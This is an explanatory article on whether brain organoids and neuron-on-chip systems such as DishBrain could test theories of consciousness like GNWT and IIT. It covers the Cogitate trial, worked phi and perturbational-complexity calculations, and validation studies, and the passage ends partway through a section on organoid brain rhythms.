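# Brain organoids and neuron-on-chip systems as tests of theories of consciousness

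## The living systems and the idea of using them as tests

A brain organoid (or neural organoid) is a three-dimensional cluster of brain cells grown from stem cells. It partly organises itself like a region of the developing brain. Laboratories have grown organoids for more than a decade, mostly to study diseases and early stages of development that are hard to observe in a living person. Researchers also transplant organoids into rats and mice, and they build neuron-on-chip systems, in which living neurons grow on an array of electrodes that a computer uses to record and stimulate them.

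Some philosophers and neuroscientists have also suggested using this tissue to test theories of consciousness. These theories disagree about which physical arrangements produce experience, and lab-grown tissue comes in many arrangements, while human brains come in more or less one. If researchers can rearrange living neurons while keeping the neurons themselves, they might find out which theories are right, or at least which are wrong. Nobody has shown that any of these systems is conscious, and it is disputed whether they could work as tests.

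### From stem cells to organoids

Researchers grow brain organoids from pluripotent stem cells, which can still develop into nearly any type of cell in the body. Some lines of these cells come from early embryos. Others start as skin or blood cells, which biologists treat with a mix of factors until they return to the stem-cell state. *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021), a report from the US National Academies, describes how the stem cells then clump together, multiply and mature into several types that assemble themselves into structures with some features of an organ.

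In *‘Consciousnessoids’*, the neuroethicist Andrea Lavazza (2021) describes how technicians grow a brain organoid. They first grow a ball of tissue with some embryonic features. They then take cells from the layer that would give rise to the nervous system, set them in droplets of gel and float them in a nutrient broth inside a rotating vessel. Neurons appear after about ten days, and after thirty days the cluster has regions that resemble parts of a fetal brain.

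*Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* points out that heart organoids begin to beat on their own once they mature. Neurons in a brain organoid likewise start firing without any outside signal. Anyone with a microscope can see that a heart organoid is beating, but no comparable observation would show that a brain organoid was having an experience.

Without guidance, an organoid's cells develop into types found in several brain regions, and organoids vary considerably from one another. Researchers can add signalling molecules to steer the tissue towards a single region. In a cortical organoid, that region is the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain.

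Even good organoids are crude copies of a brain. In 2021 the National Academies reported that they were typically under 4 millimetres across and had fewer than 2 to 3 million cells. A human brain has close to 86 billion neurons and nearly 2,000 cell types, the Stanford organoid researcher Sergiu Pașca said in a podcast interview with Sean Carroll (2026), *Sergiu Pasca on What We Can Learn from Artificial Brain Organoids*. Organoids ordinarily have no blood vessels, so oxygen can't reach deep into the tissue and the core tends to die. Most also lack microglia, the brain's immune cells. As of the 2021 report, organoid neurons stopped maturing at about the stage of a newborn's.

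Researchers can make more complex tissue by letting organoids of different kinds fuse into an assembloid, in which neurons from each grow into the other. Pașca's group joined cortical organoids to organoids resembling the striatum, a deeper region that helps coordinate movement and motivation. The cortical neurons grew fibres into the striatal organoids and formed synapses there.

Researchers can also put the tissue into a live animal. The host's blood vessels grow into the graft, and the human neurons can mature, receive signals from the animal's neurons and send signals back. Human cells added to an embryo before its organs begin to form can end up throughout the body, and biologists call such an animal a chimera. Cells added later generally stay in the nervous system and count as a transplant.

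### Neurons on electrodes

A neuron-on-chip system usually lacks most of this structure. Researchers spread neurons in a flat layer over a plate studded with tiny electrodes. When a neuron fires, charged particles cross its membrane and briefly change the voltage in the surrounding fluid. A nearby electrode picks up the change, and a computer records it. The electrodes can also make nearby neurons fire by delivering a small pulse of current. Software can link recording and stimulation in a closed loop, so that the cells' activity changes the stimulation they receive next.

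In DishBrain, the best-known example, Brett Kagan and colleagues connected human and rodent neurons to a simulated game resembling Pong. *Playing Brains* examines the experiment's ethical implications. According to the National Academies, flat cultures do not form the stereotyped, complex circuits of a brain. In a system like DishBrain, the electrodes and software therefore supply much of the organisation that the tissue lacks.

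### Terms

Consciousness here means having any subjective experience, however faint. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth borrows his working definition from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that a creature is conscious if being that creature feels like something. No thought or emotion is necessary.

Sentience is narrower, meaning the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Some authors, as Seth complains, use the word for mere responsiveness to stimulation, without implying any experience. Kagan's team used it in that sense when they described DishBrain.

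A system's substrate is the material it is made of, here living neurons and their supporting cells. Its architecture is how its parts connect and what functions they perform together. Functionalists hold that minds depend on function and that the material matters only insofar as it can perform the required functions. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the heart, arguing that whatever pumps blood is a heart, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium. Computational functionalism is the stronger thesis that the functions are computations, which would allow a suitably programmed computer to be conscious. The philosopher John Searle opposed this view by comparing consciousness to digestion, since even a perfect simulation of a stomach does not digest anything.

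### What the theories say matters

Most of the leading scientific theories of consciousness concern architecture, but they emphasize different features of it. In recurrent processing theory, the feature is feedback within sensory areas. According to the theory, the first sweep of signals from lower to higher visual areas produces no experience, which arises only when the higher areas send signals back down. Similar loops also exist in circuits that nobody associates with consciousness, so defenders of the theory need to explain which loops produce experience.

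Defenders of global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) think that consciousness requires more than local feedback. In their view, many specialised brain systems work unconsciously and in parallel. A piece of information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for access to a widespread network and that network broadcasts it to the other systems. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is a prominent part of this network. A late surge of activity, known as ignition, marks the moment when the information becomes conscious.

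Higher-order theories require a kind of self-monitoring. On this view, seeing a red apple is conscious only if the system also represents itself as seeing one. Critics ask how a higher-order representation that is itself unconscious could make another state conscious.

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from the character of experience and works back to the kind of physical system that could support it. According to IIT, consciousness is a system's causal power over itself as a whole. Its measure, phi, is how much of that power the system would lose if it were divided into parts in the least damaging way.

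Other researchers favour brainstem-centred accounts, in which experience depends on the arousal systems at the base of the brain. On this view, cortical tissue alone would not be enough, however complex its wiring. *Human brain slice cultures* reports that many neuroscientists regard the arousal systems, and loops through the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain), as necessary for conscious experience.

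Substrate matters most in views that tie consciousness to life. Seth argues that feelings arise from the brain's predictions about a body that it has to keep alive, which would make metabolism and self-maintenance part of the explanation. He does not infer that everything alive is conscious, though some biologists believe that even single cells are. He is also unsure whether a living system needs a body to be conscious, and he calls organoids an interesting test case for that question. Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, are more sceptical. They argue that consciousness depends on embodiment, and most organoids have neither sensory input nor motor output.

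### Changing one thing at a time

These disagreements are hard to settle by comparing a human brain with a computer, because the two differ in material and in nearly everything else. A large language model, for instance, has nothing like the brain's arousal systems or the loops between thalamus and cortex. If the brain is conscious and the computer is not, we can't tell from the comparison whether the difference is due to substrate or architecture.

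Philosophers have a thought experiment for this problem. They imagine replacing someone's neurons, one at a time, with little machines that receive and send exactly the same signals, and ask whether anything about the person's experience would change. Nobody can carry out this replacement, which would change the substrate but keep the architecture. Carroll described Pașca's work as roughly the inverse, which is apt in one respect, because organoid researchers keep living neurons and choose their arrangement.

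| | Architecture of a whole brain | A different architecture |
|---|---|---|
| **Living neurons** | A human brain | DishBrain |
| **Non-living material** | A simulation that copies a brain's wiring diagram | A digital computer running a language model |

The language model differs from the human brain in both substrate and arrangement. According to the proposal, DishBrain differs only in arrangement, because it is also made of neurons. But cultured neurons are younger than those in an adult brain and lack some of the usual supporting cells, so the substrate arguably differs a little too.

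The bottom left cell is contentious for another reason. Computational functionalists will grant that a good enough simulation shares the brain's architecture, but proponents of IIT will not, because phi depends on the physical wiring of the machine running it. In a published example that Chandaria and colleagues describe, a network of four units that feed back on one another has a phi of about 391, while a computer of 117 units that reproduces its output exactly has a phi below 6. Under IIT, a neuromorphic chip with the right physical connections would fit the cell better, because its circuits imitate neurons directly. Which systems share an architecture therefore depends partly on the theory being tested.

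Florentin Koch (2026) develops a more detailed version of the table in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*. Koch separates physical realisation (biological, electronic or hybrid) from causal organisation, and adds what he calls dynamic regime, which covers timing and whether signals are continuous or discrete. Organoids, neuron-on-chip systems, neuromorphic chips and simulations built on wiring diagrams would have different combinations of these three properties.

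Koch worries that researchers derive their indicators of consciousness from humans and other animals and then apply them to AI, assuming that an indicator means the same thing in both. He proposes that they check whether an indicator keeps behaving the same way as they vary one property after another of the systems they test. If it does not, the assumption is doubtful. Even if it does, the indicator has only passed a necessary test, because nobody knows independently which of the systems are conscious.

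### The Cogitate trial

The most ambitious test of theories of consciousness in humans so far explains much of why researchers are looking for new test systems, even though humans can say what they are experiencing.

The Cogitate Consortium, a group of 12 laboratories, tested IIT against GNWT. Proponents of both theories agreed in advance with neutral researchers on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure, and neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reports the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Researchers scanned 120 participants with functional MRI and recorded magnetic fields outside the heads of another 102.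 The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull.

The two camps disagreed about where and when the brain would represent what people saw. IIT's proponents expected activity and synchrony in the back of the cortex for as long as the picture was shown. GNWT's proponents expected the prefrontal cortex to be involved, with a burst of activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished.

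Each camp got something right. The researchers could use activity at the back of the cortex, and less accurately in the prefrontal cortex, to tell whether a participant was looking at a face or an object. Some sites at the back also stayed active for as long as the picture was there, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony that IIT's proponents had predicted. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the pair of bursts that the other camp had predicted, although participants could plainly see the picture disappear. A looser search found one electrode with the pattern, at earlier times than predicted. Prefrontal activity also gave little or no sign of which way a face was pointing, which participants could see too.

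Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* called the outcome effectively a draw. Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson is about the measurements rather than the theories.

The trial tested where each theory places consciousness in the brain. It did not test the mathematical or computational core of either theory, which Ferrante and colleagues say is difficult to do directly. A theorist whose prediction fails can therefore move the workspace, or the region of high phi, to another part of the brain and keep the theory. The same gap led the signatories of a 2023 open letter, eventually more than 100, to call IIT pseudoscience. They argued that nobody could falsify its central claims with current technology. The experimenters were also limited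 to varying the pictures and the task, and could not rewire anyone's brain to see whether a workspace, or a high phi, makes a difference to consciousness.

Ferrante and colleagues look to animal studies to complement their findings, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes how to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Moving from animals to tissue in a dish is a further inference, but a natural one if the problem with brains is that researchers cannot choose their architecture.

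### Lavazza's proposal

Four years before the trial appeared in *Nature*, Lavazza suggested that organoids could become "a first direct test bed" for theories of consciousness. He complained that researchers studying consciousness lack an ordinary scientific tool, the ability to reproduce what they study. Hundreds of thousands of babies are born every day, and nearly all become conscious adults, but nobody can assemble the process step by step to see which steps are needed.

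Lavazza proposed building tissue specifically to test each theory. He doubted that it made sense to test the theories directly on existing organoids, because the theories make specific assumptions about an adult brain that interacts with its surroundings, and organoids are very different from that. For GNWT, researchers would fuse organoids into an assembloid that mimics the smallest network the theory requires for consciousness. Lavazza called such constructions "consciousnessoids". They would probably have to be far larger than present organoids, and he guessed that they would need hundreds of millions of neurons.

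Researchers would then record from the tissue and compare its activity with that of human brains in known states, such as waking, sleep and anaesthesia. They could also adapt the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how varied and widespread the brain's response is to a pulse of stimulation. Lavazza thought that even consistently negative results would be useful, since they could exclude consciousness at a given stage of growth or under given conditions.

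That would follow only if the index worked in organoids, but its developers calibrated it on people who could later report whether they had been conscious. To address this, Lavazza proposed extending it gradually, from adults in different states to newborns, other primates, rodents and finally organoids. With each step, the subjects are less like the people whose reports could confirm the result.

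Lavazza also made more adventurous suggestions. One was to attach heat-sensitive cells to an assembloid that already drives a piece of muscle, and see whether a normally painful stimulus produces a distinctive movement. Another was to try to create an artificial memory in a sufficiently large organoid, as researchers had done in mice. The researchers used light to activate the mice's smell circuits instead of presenting a real odour, and their reward or aversion circuits instead of giving a real treat or shock. The mice then behaved as if they had learned the association in the usual way. Lavazza conceded that an organoid would have no behaviour to show whether the memory had formed, let alone whether it felt like anything.

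The same concession applies to consciousnessoids in general. They could not speak, and at most they might twitch an attached muscle. Suppose somebody builds a workspace out of living neurons and it ignites on cue. A supporter of GNWT could take the recording to show that the tissue is conscious, while a supporter of a brainstem-centred account could take the same recording to show that ignition is not enough for consciousness.

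## What the theories predict for neural tissue and how it could be measured

Some patients with severe brain injuries can't speak or move, so their behaviour does not show whether they are aware of anything. Doctors can still look in their brains for the kind of activity that a theory associates with consciousness. Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023) take the same approach to organoids in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids*. They work out what an organoid would need to be conscious under GNWT, IIT and the less familiar temporal circuit hypothesis, but they do not try to settle whether any organoid is conscious.

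The comparison with patients is limited. Before their injuries, the patients talked and acted like everyone else, so nobody doubts that their brains could once support consciousness, but organoids have no such history. A theory might therefore be right about human brains and still not apply to organoids, as Owen and colleagues acknowledge.

The three theories also address somewhat different things. The temporal circuit hypothesis concerns awareness of one's surroundings. GNWT concerns information that a creature can use for thought, speech and action. IIT concerns experience itself, which might in principle occur in something that can neither sense nor act. An organoid could therefore lack what the first two theories describe and still feel something.

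### Networks and workspaces

The temporal circuit hypothesis links consciousness to alternating activity in two cortical networks. The default mode network is active when attention turns inward, and the dorsal attention network is active when it turns outward. Owen and colleagues give the example of a driver daydreaming on the way to work, whose attention shifts immediately to the steering wheel when another car cuts in. In a conscious brain, activity passes from one network to the other through a series of intermediate states. The anterior insula, a region folded deep in the side of the brain, regulates these shifts. Under anaesthesia or after a severe injury, both networks are active less often.

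A conscious organoid would need counterparts of both networks, a regulator, and some information about its environment. Owen and colleagues allow that unfamiliar structures might do these jobs, and they raise the possibility of attaching artificial sensors. They think the self is a harder problem. On this hypothesis, being conscious means representing oneself in relation to the world, and researchers can assume that human volunteers have a self that does this. Trees and kidney organoids presumably have no self, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that a brain organoid has one, in the relevant sense, without first showing that it is conscious.

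GNWT has a more definite list of parts: specialised systems, a workspace that receives information from them, and long-range connections that broadcast it back. Under GNWT, a computer or an organoid organised in this way could be conscious, even if its parts differ from those in a human brain.

Finding the parts in an organoid would be difficult. Neuroscientists can tell that Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, is specialised for speech because it becomes active when people speak. An organoid does not speak, see or hear, so researchers could only guess what its regions are specialised for by comparing their anatomy with that of a mature brain. They would also have to say what information could enter the workspace of a system without sense organs.

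DishBrain at least has inputs and outputs. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* (2023) assesses it against several theories and finds that it has a few of the parts GNWT requires. It has cortical neurons. Some track the ball, which might count as a minimal form of attention, and others move the paddle. But it lacks long-term memory and any system for assigning value. The article concludes that DishBrain does not meet GNWT's conditions, but that later versions might.

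How much later depends on how many systems a broadcast must reach to count as global. Owen and colleagues note that on some readings a workspace could consist of just several units. If so, a neuron-on-chip system might have one quite soon. If the workspace has to serve language, planning and memory, Lavazza's guess of hundreds of millions of neurons looks more realistic. The evidence for the theory comes from brains that have all of these systems, so it can't show which of them are necessary for consciousness.

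Recurrent processing theory has a similar difficulty. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* finds in DishBrain something like the first fast sweep of signals from sensory to motor areas, but very little of the feedback that is supposed to produce experience. The culture has no cortical layers and no higher areas to send signals back. That reading is reasonable if the theory is about feedback between areas of a visual system. But neurons in a dish do form synapses back onto one another, so if any feedback is enough, DishBrain easily meets the theory's requirement.

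Higher-order theories give the least reason to expect consciousness in organoids or flat cultures. Neither is known to represent its own states, and supporters of these theories usually attribute that ability to the prefrontal cortex. Resembling prefrontal tissue would not by itself make an organoid much more likely to be conscious, because a higher-order representation has to be about some other state, such as seeing red, and the organoid would have no such states to represent.

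### The brainstem and the body

Supporters of brainstem-centred accounts can rule out consciousness in most present organoids, which have no working arousal system. One argument for their view is that surgeons who electrically stimulate a patient's cortex can produce sensations of light or sound, but hardly ever pain. Dolan (2026) reports in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness* that two neuroscientists take this to suggest that raw consciousness arises in the brainstem.

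If brainstem theories of consciousness are right, a large, well-organised cortical organoid would feel nothing, while a much smaller piece of brainstem tissue might be a reason to worry. I don't think the surgical evidence supports that conclusion, because it comes from patients whose brainstems were working throughout.

In the same surgery, stimulating the cortex can also produce an experience of light, which fits a cortical theory just as well. At most, the absence of pain suggests that feelings and visual experiences depend on different parts of the brain.

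Theories that tie consciousness to the body would also rule out consciousness in an organoid in a dish, which has a metabolism but no heartbeat, breathing or temperature to regulate. According to *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, a growing number of neuroscientists and philosophers since 2020 have called worries about organoid consciousness unscientific. They cite the simple structure of organoids, their lack of a body and surroundings, and a consensus among neuroscientists that consciousness in them is not feasible, at least in the near future. The article argues that it is too early to dismiss the possibility. The appeal to consensus is the weakest of the three points, since neuroscientists do not agree on a theory that implies this conclusion.

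### A small calculation of phi

Of the theories, IIT most readily allows for consciousness in tissue without senses. Its proponents start from five features they find in every experience: it exists for its subject, has parts, is specific, is unified, and has definite limits. They infer that the physical basis of experience must have matching properties. It must act on itself, its elements must contribute causes and effects, and those causes and effects must have a specific form. It must also be irreducible to separate pieces and have a definite boundary, which they place where phi is highest.

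The requirement of unity is easiest to see in a system of two units. Suppose A and B can each be on or off, and at every step each copies the other's last state. Knowing the present state of both units lets us predict both of their next states, which is two bits of information, or the answers to two yes-or-no questions.

To test whether the system is unified, we cut it by replacing the signals in one direction with coin flips. If we cut the connection from A to B, we can still predict A's next state, but B's becomes random, so we lose one bit of information. Cutting the connection from B to A also loses one bit. Every possible cut loses information, and phi is the smallest loss, which is one bit.

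Now suppose that B copies A, but A switches on and off at random, regardless of B's state. We can predict only B's next state, which is one bit. Cutting the connection from A to B would lose that bit, but cutting from B to A loses nothing because no signal passes in that direction.

| System | Information intact | Lost by cutting A to B | Lost by cutting B to A | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
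| Only B copies A | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

This is a simplification of the current version of IIT, whose formula considers causes as well as effects and applies to the particular state a system is in. But the weakest cut plays the same role in that formula, so a network with no loops has a phi of zero, however many neurons it contains and however active they are.

*What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* argues that IIT is the only theory of those it considers that allows DishBrain to be conscious. It infers that DishBrain's phi is above zero, and even high, because the neurons fire, respond to the game and improve with feedback. That evidence is not enough, because in the one-way pair B responds to A every time and phi is still zero. Some of DishBrain's feedback also travels through a computer outside the tissue. The culture's phi probably is above zero, but because its neurons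 connect to one another in loops, not because of how it performs in the game. Nobody has measured how high it is.

Nobody could measure integrated information exactly, because that would mean checking every way to divide the neurons into two groups. There are 524,287 ways to divide 20 neurons, and for 100 neurons the number has 30 digits. Researchers would also need to know how the system would behave from every possible state.

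In IIT, consciousness comes in degrees, so an organoid with positive phi need not have experience resembling a human's. Owen and colleagues point out that even a single photodiode might have a minimal amount of consciousness. Some readers consider this a strength of the theory and others a reason to reject it. For organoids, it shifts the question from whether they are conscious to how conscious they are and whether they feel anything like pain.

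### Local and global theories

Much of the disagreement between the theories is about how large a network has to be to produce consciousness. According to global theories, of which GNWT is the clearest example, consciousness requires activity that links systems across the brain. According to local theories, a small network can be enough. The neurobiologist Semir Zeki holds a strongly local view. Different parts of the visual cortex process colour and motion, and Zeki found that people perceive an object's colour slightly before its motion. He concluded that there is no single visual consciousness and that each area produces its own "microconsciousness".

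If Zeki is right, a few millimetres of tissue resembling one visual area might be enough for some form of experience, even without the rest of a brain. Sceptics about organoids often assume a global theory of consciousness, and people who hold a local theory have no reason to accept arguments that depend on that assumption.

Still, the local view is better supported for brains than for tissue in a dish. Zeki's subjects were awake adults whose visual areas received signals from the eyes and the brainstem. Evidence that an area makes its own contribution to experience under those conditions does not show that it could produce experience alone.

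The table applies the theories to three kinds of system. Where nobody has published an analysis, the entry is an inference from what the theory requires.

| Theory | Organoid in a dish | DishBrain | Human tissue in a live animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal circuit hypothesis | Lacks senses and any known counterpart of the two networks | Has input, but no known counterpart of the two networks | Could join networks that the animal already has |
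| GNWT | No identifiable workspace | Too few specialised systems, unless a very small workspace counts | Could contribute to the animal's workspace |
| Recurrent processing | Has loops, but nothing sensory to process | Depends on which loops count | Could take part in sensory feedback |
| Higher-order theories | No sign of self-monitoring | No sign of self-monitoring | Depends on whether the animal monitors its own states |
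| IIT | Possible, to a degree | Possible, to a degree | Possible, as part of the animal's brain or separately |
| Microconsciousness | Possible in a small network | Possible in a small network | Possible in a small network |
| Brainstem-centred accounts | No, without arousal systems | No | The animal's brainstem could supply arousal |
| Body-based accounts | No | Doubtful, since a paddle is not a body | The animal supplies a body |

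### The perturbational complexity index

Because phi cannot be calculated in practice, researchers use the perturbational complexity index, which Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013, as a rough substitute. They stimulate the brain with a pulse and measure how complex the response is. Lavazza explains that the index should be low if the parts of the brain have stopped communicating, because the response stays near the place where the pulse arrived. It should also be low if the parts communicate but all do the same thing, because the response is then large but simple. Only a response that spreads widely and differs from place to place gets a high score.

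For this measurement, a magnetic coil held against the head delivers a brief pulse that makes neurons in the cortex underneath fire, and electrodes on the scalp record the response. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness*, for example, used 62 electrodes and analysed the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse. A computer model then estimates which parts of the cortex produced the signals.

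The next step converts the recording into a grid of ones and zeros, with parts of the cortex along one side and times along the other. An entry is one if that part's activity at that time differs from its level before the pulse by more than chance would explain, and zero otherwise.

A Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm, related to the ones that make zip files, then measures how repetitive the grid is. It reads the digits in order and starts a new chunk whenever it reaches a sequence it could not have copied from earlier digits, so a more varied grid produces more chunks.

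For example, observing four brain regions at four moments gives 16 digits. In a repetitive response, every region switches on and off in step, and the digits are 1010 1010 1010 1010. After the first two digits, the algorithm can copy everything else, so it needs only three chunks: 1, 0 and the rest. In a varied response, the regions behave differently, and the digits might be 1011 0001 0111 0100, which takes seven chunks: 1, 0, 11, 00, 010, 111 and 0100. Both responses contain eight ones, so they are equally active, but the second is harder to predict.

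The last step corrects for the length of the recording and the amount of activity. The formula in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* divides the number of chunks by LH/log₂L, which is roughly the number expected in a random series. L is the number of digits, and H is their entropy, which reaches its maximum of 1 when ones and zeros are equally common. In the example, L is 16 and H is 1, so the divisor is 4 and the scores are 0.75 and 1.75. Real scores are lower because real grids are far larger and the formula is only accurate for long series. Researchers usually repeat the procedure at several places on the head and keep the highest score.

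### Validation in people

To find a cut-off, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues (2016) compared scores from conscious and unconscious periods in 150 healthy or brain-injured people who could communicate. The conscious periods included some when people were unresponsive, because they were dreaming or had taken the anaesthetic ketamine, but afterwards reported experiences. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious periods in every case.

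The team could then apply the cut-off to patients who cannot report anything. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* repeated the test in 24 people with severe brain injuries. Twelve were in a minimally conscious state, meaning they showed slight but definite signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Eleven of these twelve scored above the cut-off. Eleven other patients were awake but showed no signs of awareness, and seven of them scored at or below the cut-off.

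The other four had high scores. They may have been the kind of patient the index is meant to find, conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong about them. The test can't distinguish these possibilities, so doctors have to rely on how well it did with people who could speak.

The index also requires at least 60 electrodes and complex statistics, which few hospitals outside academic centres can manage, according to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*. A faster version based on transitions between states of activity performs nearly as well, with a sensitivity of 91.9 per cent.

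### Rats, slices and cultures

The index is no longer used only in people. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reproduced it in rats, using electrical pulses delivered inside the skull. Scores fell sharply when the rats went from wakefulness to general anaesthesia. Under anaesthesia, brief pauses in neuronal firing seemed to cut the complex responses short. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* describes a variant for this kind of work that uses the firing of groups of neurons instead of scalp recordings.

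Slices of cortex kept alive in a dish show a similar contrast. Left alone, they produce slow waves like those of deep sleep, in which neurons fire together and then fall silent together. Chemicals that imitate the brain's arousal signals reduce the slow waves and make the responses to a pulse more complex.

Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, tried the same thing in a simpler system, cortical neurons separated and regrown on an electrode array. These cultures also fired in a slow, synchronised rhythm. Adding carbachol, which mimics one of the arousal signals, made their spontaneous activity much more complex, but the perturbational index rose only moderately, unlike in slices and whole brains. Colombi and colleagues suggested that complex responses require a suitable circuit architecture as well as the right chemistry.

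Cortical slices respond to arousal chemicals much as a waking brain does, but regrown cultures of cortical neurons do not. A slice keeps the layers and connections that the cortex built during development, which a regrown culture has lost. The difference in response is therefore useful evidence about the role of architecture, whatever one thinks about consciousness.

### Islands of awareness

In 2020 Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini coined the term "island of awareness" for a conscious system that receives no input from the world or the body and cannot express itself through movement. They discussed three possible examples: brains kept alive outside the body, parts of the brain that surgeons have disconnected, and brain organoids.

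The first example has some basis in a real experiment. In 2019 a team at Yale University removed the brains of pigs that had died hours earlier and infused them with a chemical mixture. According to Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?*, neurons recovered some of their functions, including the ability to transmit electrical signals.

The argument for islands starts from dreams. A dreamer is largely cut off from the surroundings and almost unable to move, but plainly has experiences. Consciousness at a given moment therefore does not seem to depend on input and output at that moment. If so, we can't rule out consciousness in a brain just because it is disconnected, and we need a measure that does not rely on behaviour, such as the perturbational index.

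The argument from dreams works better for a brain removed from an adult than for an organoid. People dream about things like those they have encountered while awake, and years of seeing and moving have shaped their brains. An organoid has no such history. Dreams show that an established mind can continue for a while without input from the world, but not that a mind could start without it.

The second kind of candidate results from hemispherotomy, a surgery for severe epilepsy. Surgeons cut the connections of a diseased hemisphere but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient wakes up and talks using the other hemisphere, so what the patient says cannot show whether the disconnected one feels anything.

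Michele Colombo and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex of awake humans*, recorded the brain activity of ten children before hemispherotomy and up to three years after it. Although the children were awake, the researchers found strong slow waves over the disconnected cortex, resembling those of deep sleep and anaesthesia. The waves persisted throughout the follow-up.

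The result suggests that these islands are not conscious, or are at least in a sleep-like state. It also fits brainstem-centred accounts, since the operation separates the cortex from the arousal systems. It is not conclusive, because people woken from sleep with slow waves sometimes report dreams, and the tissue was diseased before the operation. But the islands are probably the closest available human comparison for a large cortical organoid, and the result suggests that even mature cortex does not maintain wakeful activity by itself.

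### Testing tissue that cannot report

Lucia Melloni, a neuroscientist at Ruhr University Bochum who helped to lead the Cogitate trial, wants researchers to have tests ready before they need them. She and Stanislas Dehaene, the best-known proponent of GNWT, proposed an experimental framework for assessing consciousness in organoids in a special issue of *Neuron* on 11 November 2026. They present it as a way of getting closer to knowing whether organoids are conscious. Weiler (2026), in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*, reports that Melloni does not believe organoids are conscious now but thinks they conceivably could be in future, given how fast the technology is developing.

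Researchers who disagree about consciousness, including Melloni, Dehaene, Seth and Victor Lamme (who developed recurrent processing theory), worked together on *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025). Any test for consciousness in organoids will need similar cooperation, because supporters of rival theories would expect different tissue to test positive.

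A test for neural tissue will also need to be calibrated for that tissue. Chandaria and colleagues explain that a test's sensitivity (the share of conscious subjects it detects) and specificity (the share of unconscious subjects it correctly rules out) both depend on the population being tested. A test that works well in adults becomes less reliable as its subjects become less like them. For example, the cut-off of 0.31 is for scalp recordings of human brains, and there is no reason to expect it to apply to a few millimetres of tissue on an electrode array.

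A deeper worry is that the index may track something that only accompanies consciousness in people. Hakwan Lau's team raised this concern about several standard experiments in a paper that Neuroscience News covered in 2026. For instance, flashing a second image can stop people from seeing the first, but it also disrupts the brain's unconscious processing of the first image. Researchers who compare trials with and without the second image may therefore be measuring processing rather than experience. The team says scientists have used such ambiguous criteria to draw conclusions about organoids, among other systems.

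*A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* calculated the index for a simulated brain and found higher scores in a wake-like regime than in a sleep-like one. Few people would conclude that the simulation became conscious. Proponents of IIT in particular could not, since they hold that a simulation on an ordinary computer has very little phi. On their view, the index can rise outside a living brain while phi stays low, even though IIT inspired the index.

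Researchers can respond by extending a test one step at a time, as in Lavazza's plan, from people to animals and only then to tissue. The rat experiment illustrates the step to animals. Rats can't describe their experiences, but their brains are much like ours, and anaesthetics that make people unconscious also make rats stop responding. When the index falls in both species under these drugs, we have some reason to trust it in rats.

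Results from cortical slices weaken the case for using the index on organoids. The slices' scores also rise when researchers add arousal chemicals, but we have no other way to tell whether a slice has become conscious, and most neuroscientists presumably think it has not. If they are right, the index can rise without consciousness, and a high score in an organoid would be weak evidence of consciousness. Otherwise, the index may be working properly, and some laboratories have been making pieces of cortex conscious for years.

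The index still has some value because, as Chandaria and colleagues also note, a weak test can justify a change in confidence without settling the question. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a certain assembloid is conscious, and that a high score is three times as likely if it is conscious as if it is not. After a high score, they should raise their estimate to about 3 per cent. The factor of three is assumed here, however. Researchers can estimate it for people from hundreds of reports, but they have no such reports from organoids.

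## Organoids and assembloids grown in a dish

Most brain organoids are kept in a dish, with no senses, muscles or host animal. They are electrically active, and this activity changes a great deal over several months. Some of the changes resemble those in the brains of premature babies, a finding that people on both sides of the debate about organoid consciousness cite.

### Rhythms resembling a premature baby's

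In *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids model early human brain network development* (2019), Trujillo, Gao and colleagues placed six-week-old cortical organoids on electrode arrays, two or three to a well. They recorded from eight wells once a week, from when the organoids were eight weeks old until about ten months.

At two months the organoids were silent most of the time, but about every 20 seconds many neurons fired together in a short burst. These bursts came at almost perfectly regular intervals. From four months on, a second peak of firing followed 300 to 500 milliseconds after the first, and by six months a burst contained a series of peaks, two or three per second. By ten months the intervals between bursts had become irregular.

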